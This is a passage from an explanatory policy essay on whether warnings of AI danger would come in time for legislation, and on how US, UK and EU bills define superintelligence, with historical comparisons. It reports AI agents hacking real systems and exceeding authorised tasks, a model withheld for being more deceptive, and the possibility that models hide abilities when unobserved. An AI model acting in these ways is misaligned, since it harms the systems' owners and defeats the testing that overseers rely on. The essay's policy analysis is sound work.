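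A sudden jump would be especially hard to catch. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but he doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. Regular testing limits the problem only if it is frequent. Anthropic's draft law would require a report every six months, and at the current rate, time horizons would more than triple between reports.

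### The case for repeated warnings

There is also good reason to expect many warnings before a catastrophe. Systems are likely to misbehave clumsily before they can do it well, and clumsy misbehaviour leaves traces. OpenAI's agents caused an outage, left messages that investigators could read, and wrote down their doubts about whether their actions were allowed. In AISI's test, an ordinary security alert exposed the agent.

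Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic searched its past test records, found four such incidents, and reported no others as severe. When Bonta announced California's lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Tests have also led a company to hold back a product. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

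This episode is the best evidence so far that testing can work as a warning. OpenAI found a problem before release and accepted a commercial cost, although no law required it to. The episode is weaker evidence about legislation, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided when a later model had met it. It also doesn't show how many models with similar faults have passed testing.

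Repeated incidents should also help legislators, but they aren't independent chances to pass a law, because the same president, divided Congress and companies respond each time. If each incident had a 20% chance of producing a law, five independent incidents would have a 67% chance of producing at least one, and the real chance is probably lower. People may also get used to incidents that do little damage. An election or a change of president could therefore do more than several further incidents to make the next warning useful.

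### What would make a usable warning more or less likely

The first thing to watch is how long companies take to report problems. If they met New York's 72-hour deadline once it applies, and reported early signs, like those OpenAI saw in May, as well as completed attacks, legislators would gain weeks. It would be a bad sign if victims, leaks or lawsuits kept revealing incidents before companies reported them.

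Before a much stronger model replaces the one they are studying, outside investigators also need to establish what happened. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The auditors due by 31 December could shorten investigations if they get access to internal models and are allowed to publish what they find, but they would add little if they see only what a company selects.

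Confidence in the tests should rise if they predict how models behave in ordinary use, including when the models have no sign that anyone is watching. It should fall if a model that passed turns out to have hidden an ability, or if developers can no longer rely on its written reasoning. A large, unexpected jump in an internal model's abilities would also be a bad sign, even if the model did no harm.

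The clearest evidence that legislatures can act in time after a warning would be a binding law passed in response to a near miss, whose main duties took effect within months. Congress will have a chance to pass one in 2027. If it lets the December bills lapse after another serious incident, people who favour waiting should lower their estimate of *w*, however many warnings they expect.

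## Whether a law can be written for something that does not yet exist

Even a legislature with plenty of warning would have to describe what it wanted to control, so that a company could tell before starting a project whether the result would be illegal, and a court could tell afterwards. No superintelligence exists yet to examine, so drafters have had to rely on comparisons with people, the damage a system could do, or the computing power used to build it.

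### The definitions so far

| Rule | What it measures | Who decides | Models on sale in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill: superintelligence | Exceeding people in most domains or tasks, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | A new federal department and the courts | Probably outside |
| US bill: precursor characteristics | Having any one of six abilities | The same | Leading models inside |
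| US bill: advanced AI | At least 10²⁵ training operations | The same | Leading models inside |
| UK draft bill: superintelligence | Being able to damage national security by overcoming the state | The courts | Probably outside |
| UK draft bill: precursors | Improving four skills, or pursuing automated AI research | The Home Secretary sets the details; courts try offences | Sale allowed, much further development forbidden |
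| UK shutdown amendment | Being able to compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | A government minister | Probably outside |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission | Leading models inside |
| California's SB 53: frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The legislature chose the number; developers do the counting | Leading models almost certainly inside |

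Sanders and Casar changed their definition between announcing their bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks.

A tie with people counts under the first wording but not under the second. A year ago, GPT-5.2 had arguably matched people across a broad range of tasks, since it equalled or beat experienced workers on 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval. To exceed people in most tasks, it would have had to beat them outright on more than half. Under the second wording, a court would still have to decide which tasks to count, and the answer could depend on whether occupations were weighted equally or by the hours people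 work.

ControlAI's draft for Britain defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention the system's own intelligence. Out-Law quotes a nearly identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

Under this definition, a program that could only cripple police communications might be a superintelligence, while a system that outdid every scientist might not be one if it had no means of resisting the state. That fits the ban's purpose of preventing danger, but it makes the name misleading. The definition also leaves unclear how much a system must be able to do. Even burglars circumvent the police, so a court would have to rely heavily on the phrase "serious damage".

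Sobel's shutdown amendment, which ControlAI helped to write, is even vaguer, since nobody can measure how far a system could "upend international stability". But vagueness does less harm there, because the amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and emergency powers usually leave officials some discretion. A definition has to be much more precise if an engineer can be imprisoned under it.

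### Counting operations

Computing power is the easiest thing to define. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For most language models, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

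6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is above the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill but below the one in SB 53. An engineer can do this calculation before training begins, so a company can find out which rules will apply.

But the number is a poor guide to danger. Llama 3.1 is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026 but remains above the EU's threshold. Strong models can also fall below it as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold, would now take about 4 × 10²³.

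The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, and can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Thresholds like these work reasonably well for deciding whom to inspect but much worse for deciding what to forbid, because nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take. The American bill does use its threshold to forbid things temporarily, with a pause that would begin at once for systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

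### Precursors that are already on sale

The American bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five, which are the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
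- hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

The bill's text is stricter than its official summary. Stan reports that the summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Reason describes the text as banning anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the six characteristics. Under that wording, someone who downloaded an open model that could hack would be breaking the law by keeping it.

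Del Schlangen's main criticism in Reason is that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. As evidence, he cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models could get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He adds that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Deception may be an even easier test to meet than hacking. GPT-4.5, which convinced judges it was human 73% of the time in early 2025, would probably have met it.

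The sponsors don't deny that present models have these abilities, and they treat this as a reason to act. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said of a car racing towards a cliff. In an interview released in November, Casar said that until people had better control, "we cannot just allow RSI [recursive self-improvement] to go unabated". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made a similar argument in TIME. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

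This reply has some force. If a ban on the finished system would come too late, the law has to cover something that exists earlier. If superintelligence is near, that earlier thing will probably be on sale already. Someone who shares the sponsors' view of the timing should therefore expect a good law to cover some existing products.

But the bill's text covers far too many systems. For most of the abilities it lists, it doesn't say how capable a system must be, so "the capacity to automate" AI research covers a program that adjusts a model's settings overnight as well as one that could run a laboratory. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Yet a ban on every system able to deceive people would leave few systems capable of making those breakthroughs. Schlangen is right about the wording, and the sponsors could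 address much of his criticism by specifying the level of each ability at which the bill applies.

ControlAI's draft tries to legislate for AI that does not yet exist by naming four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no more than nominal human direction. Developers must avoid "material" improvements, meaning those an expert would consider meaningful. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data, and would have to explain to Parliament how each one reduces a particular risk and review that explanation at least every six months.

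These provisions are more careful, but they would still stop useful work. The draft forbids activities designed to materially improve any of the skills, and good intentions are no defence. A British security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks could be committing a serious crime.

### One model under two definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Suppose both the American bill and ControlAI's draft had been law by then.

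Under the American bill, a prosecutor might first argue that the model was a superintelligence. Axios reported that on 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said an earlier Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. His statement would have helped the prosecutor under the sponsors' first summary, which included systems that only match people. Under the text they introduced, OpenAI could reply that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance when asked to pick the better of two research proposals. One weak result doesn't settle how a system performs in "most" domains, but the prosecutor would have to prove the case and probably couldn't.

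The prosecutor would need to show only one precursor characteristic, such as the capacity to automate at least part of AI research. OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern", and its agents complete 79% of the training-run checks it has measured. If GPT-6.2 Astra can do such work, it has that capacity, and OpenAI could neither sell the model nor use it internally.

Under the British draft, by contrast, OpenAI could go on selling the model. Nothing suggests that the model could overcome the army or the police, so it would probably not be a superintelligence there either. The draft also does not make it an offence to sell a model that already has a precursor skill. But if the model's hacking ability posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order OpenAI to restrict it for up to six months at a time.

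Under the draft law, OpenAI would commit a crime if it trained its next model in Britain to be materially better at hacking. It would also commit a crime by working there towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028, because the draft forbids pursuing automated AI research, whether or not anyone achieves it.

The last of these has a loophole. The ban applies only to AI with "material autonomy", which a system lacks if a person has approved its objectives, designs and methods before each material stage. For precursor skills, human involvement does not count under the draft if it is "nominal or perfunctory". The draft has no such rule for research, so a company might comply by having an employee approve hundreds of proposals a day without reading them. A later version could close this loophole by applying the same wording to research.

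### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Union has tried to legislate for a technology while it was changing. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. It classed a program that ranked job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not a spam filter. The proposal had no category for a model that could do both tasks, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had begun offering to developers ten months earlier.

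The member states' governments noticed the gap before the public did. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. France, the next chair, moved to include them. On 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details. The European Parliament added separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023.

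These additions nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December, after three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal that set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations comes from that deal.

Critics of early rules can fairly say that the Commission's experts chose the wrong categories. In some ways the episode is worse for early rules than the critics suggest, because the experts overlooked GPT-3, which already existed. It is hard to believe that they could describe a superintelligence.

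Supporters can point out that the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, because legislators already had a bill to add them to. If the Commission had started a new bill in January 2023 and the law had taken the same 39 months, it would have entered into force in April 2026, and its duties would have started later.

Both views are right, but about different things. The history is evidence that relying on an early description is unwise, and that it helps to have a bill ready to amend and officials who understand it. The EU was also lucky with the timing. If the Parliament and the governments had finished in the summer of 2022, as they might have with a less contentious bill, the EU's new AI law would have contained little about the most important kind of AI.

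### Three early rules that lasted

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not adopted such weapons, but a Chinese state company was already advertising one, the US Army had been developing another, and doctors knew what a laser does to a retina. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer the weapons. It still allows them to do research and to use lasers to measure distance or temporarily dazzle an enemy. More than 100 states have joined, and there is no good evidence that any army has made a practice of blinding its opponents.

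Britain legislated against human cloning twice, and the wording of the first law left a gap. In 1990 Parliament banned one technique, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by a different technique, putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. In November 2001 the High Court held that a human embryo made this way fell outside the 1990 Act altogether, because the Act defined embryos by reference to fertilisation.

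Within three weeks of that ruling, and before a higher court reversed it, Parliament passed an Act that made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". The wording covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, because it restricts what a person may do with the embryo without specifying the technique used to create it.

Many other countries have banned reproductive cloning too. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby. The bans may not be the main reason. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and few people want a cloned child enough to accept such odds.

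The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Nobody had walked on the Moon, but satellites had been flying for nearly ten years, and the two countries able to launch large ones had both agreed to the treaty. No state has since claimed the Moon, and there is no evidence of a nuclear weapon in orbit. But the Soviet Union exploited a gap in the wording by deploying a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the United States didn't treat this as a breach. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, so the rule may still fail.

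### Two that misfired

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to go further. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing them once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states are parties, and none of them has sent astronauts into space on its own rockets. The countries that might mine the Moon did not want to commit to sharing gains of unknown size. In 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own whatever they extract.

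Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 had the opposite fault, since it took full effect and covered too much. Parliament was responding to steam engines that weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. It limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. But the Act applied to vehicles moved by steam "or any other than animal power", so it already covered petrol cars when they appeared twenty years later. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 but did not free light vehicles from the other restrictions until 1896. Historians disagree about how far this held back British carmakers, who also had other problems.

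Drafters take this risk when they write "any other" to cover future inventions. The American bill's phrase "could lead to" is similarly open-ended and could burden systems that have little in common with the ones its sponsors fear.

### How superintelligence compares

| Rule | Clear object | Few makers | Little lost by abstaining | Checkable compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
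| Human cloning, 2001 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Locomotive Act, 1865 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | Yes, for now | Disputed | Partly |

In these cases, the rules that worked had a clear object and were easy to obey. Checking compliance mattered less than one might expect. Any constable could see whether a man with a flag was walking ahead of an engine, while the Outer Space Treaty gives nobody a right to inspect satellites. Five chosen cases can't establish a general pattern, and the treaty was surely easier to negotiate because there were only two space powers.

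A ban on superintelligence has the advantage that only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are near the frontier of AI development. Inspectors could partly check compliance by monitoring large data centres, at least until developers need fewer chips. But it is unclear what the law would ban, because definitions of superintelligence differ.

How much a government expects to lose by renouncing a technology depends on what it believes about that technology. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other weapons. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this will expect to lose a great deal by stopping. Legal drafting will not change that view, but evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence could change it quickly if it persuaded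 both American and Chinese leaders.

The successful rules also each forbade a late and fairly visible act, such as firing the weapon, placing the embryo or putting the bomb into orbit, and left most of the earlier research legal. A ban on superintelligence can't do the same, because the late act may be one that nobody can undo. Legislators have to forbid something earlier, and the earlier steps look much like ordinary programming.

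One option is to define the technology later. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. According to the text on congress.wiki, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would have the government test advanced AI first so that Congress could base its rules on the results. Either plan would let people who had seen more capable systems write the definition, but they would have less time to enforce it.

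Lawmakers could also regulate something narrower. Casar told the same interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill could require a named person to approve each new stage of AI research that an AI system had designed, and to record the reasons. Inspectors could read the records and question the person, which is easier than measuring intelligence. The rule would burden companies little while people still direct the research, and more as AI took over, which is a reason to pass it early.
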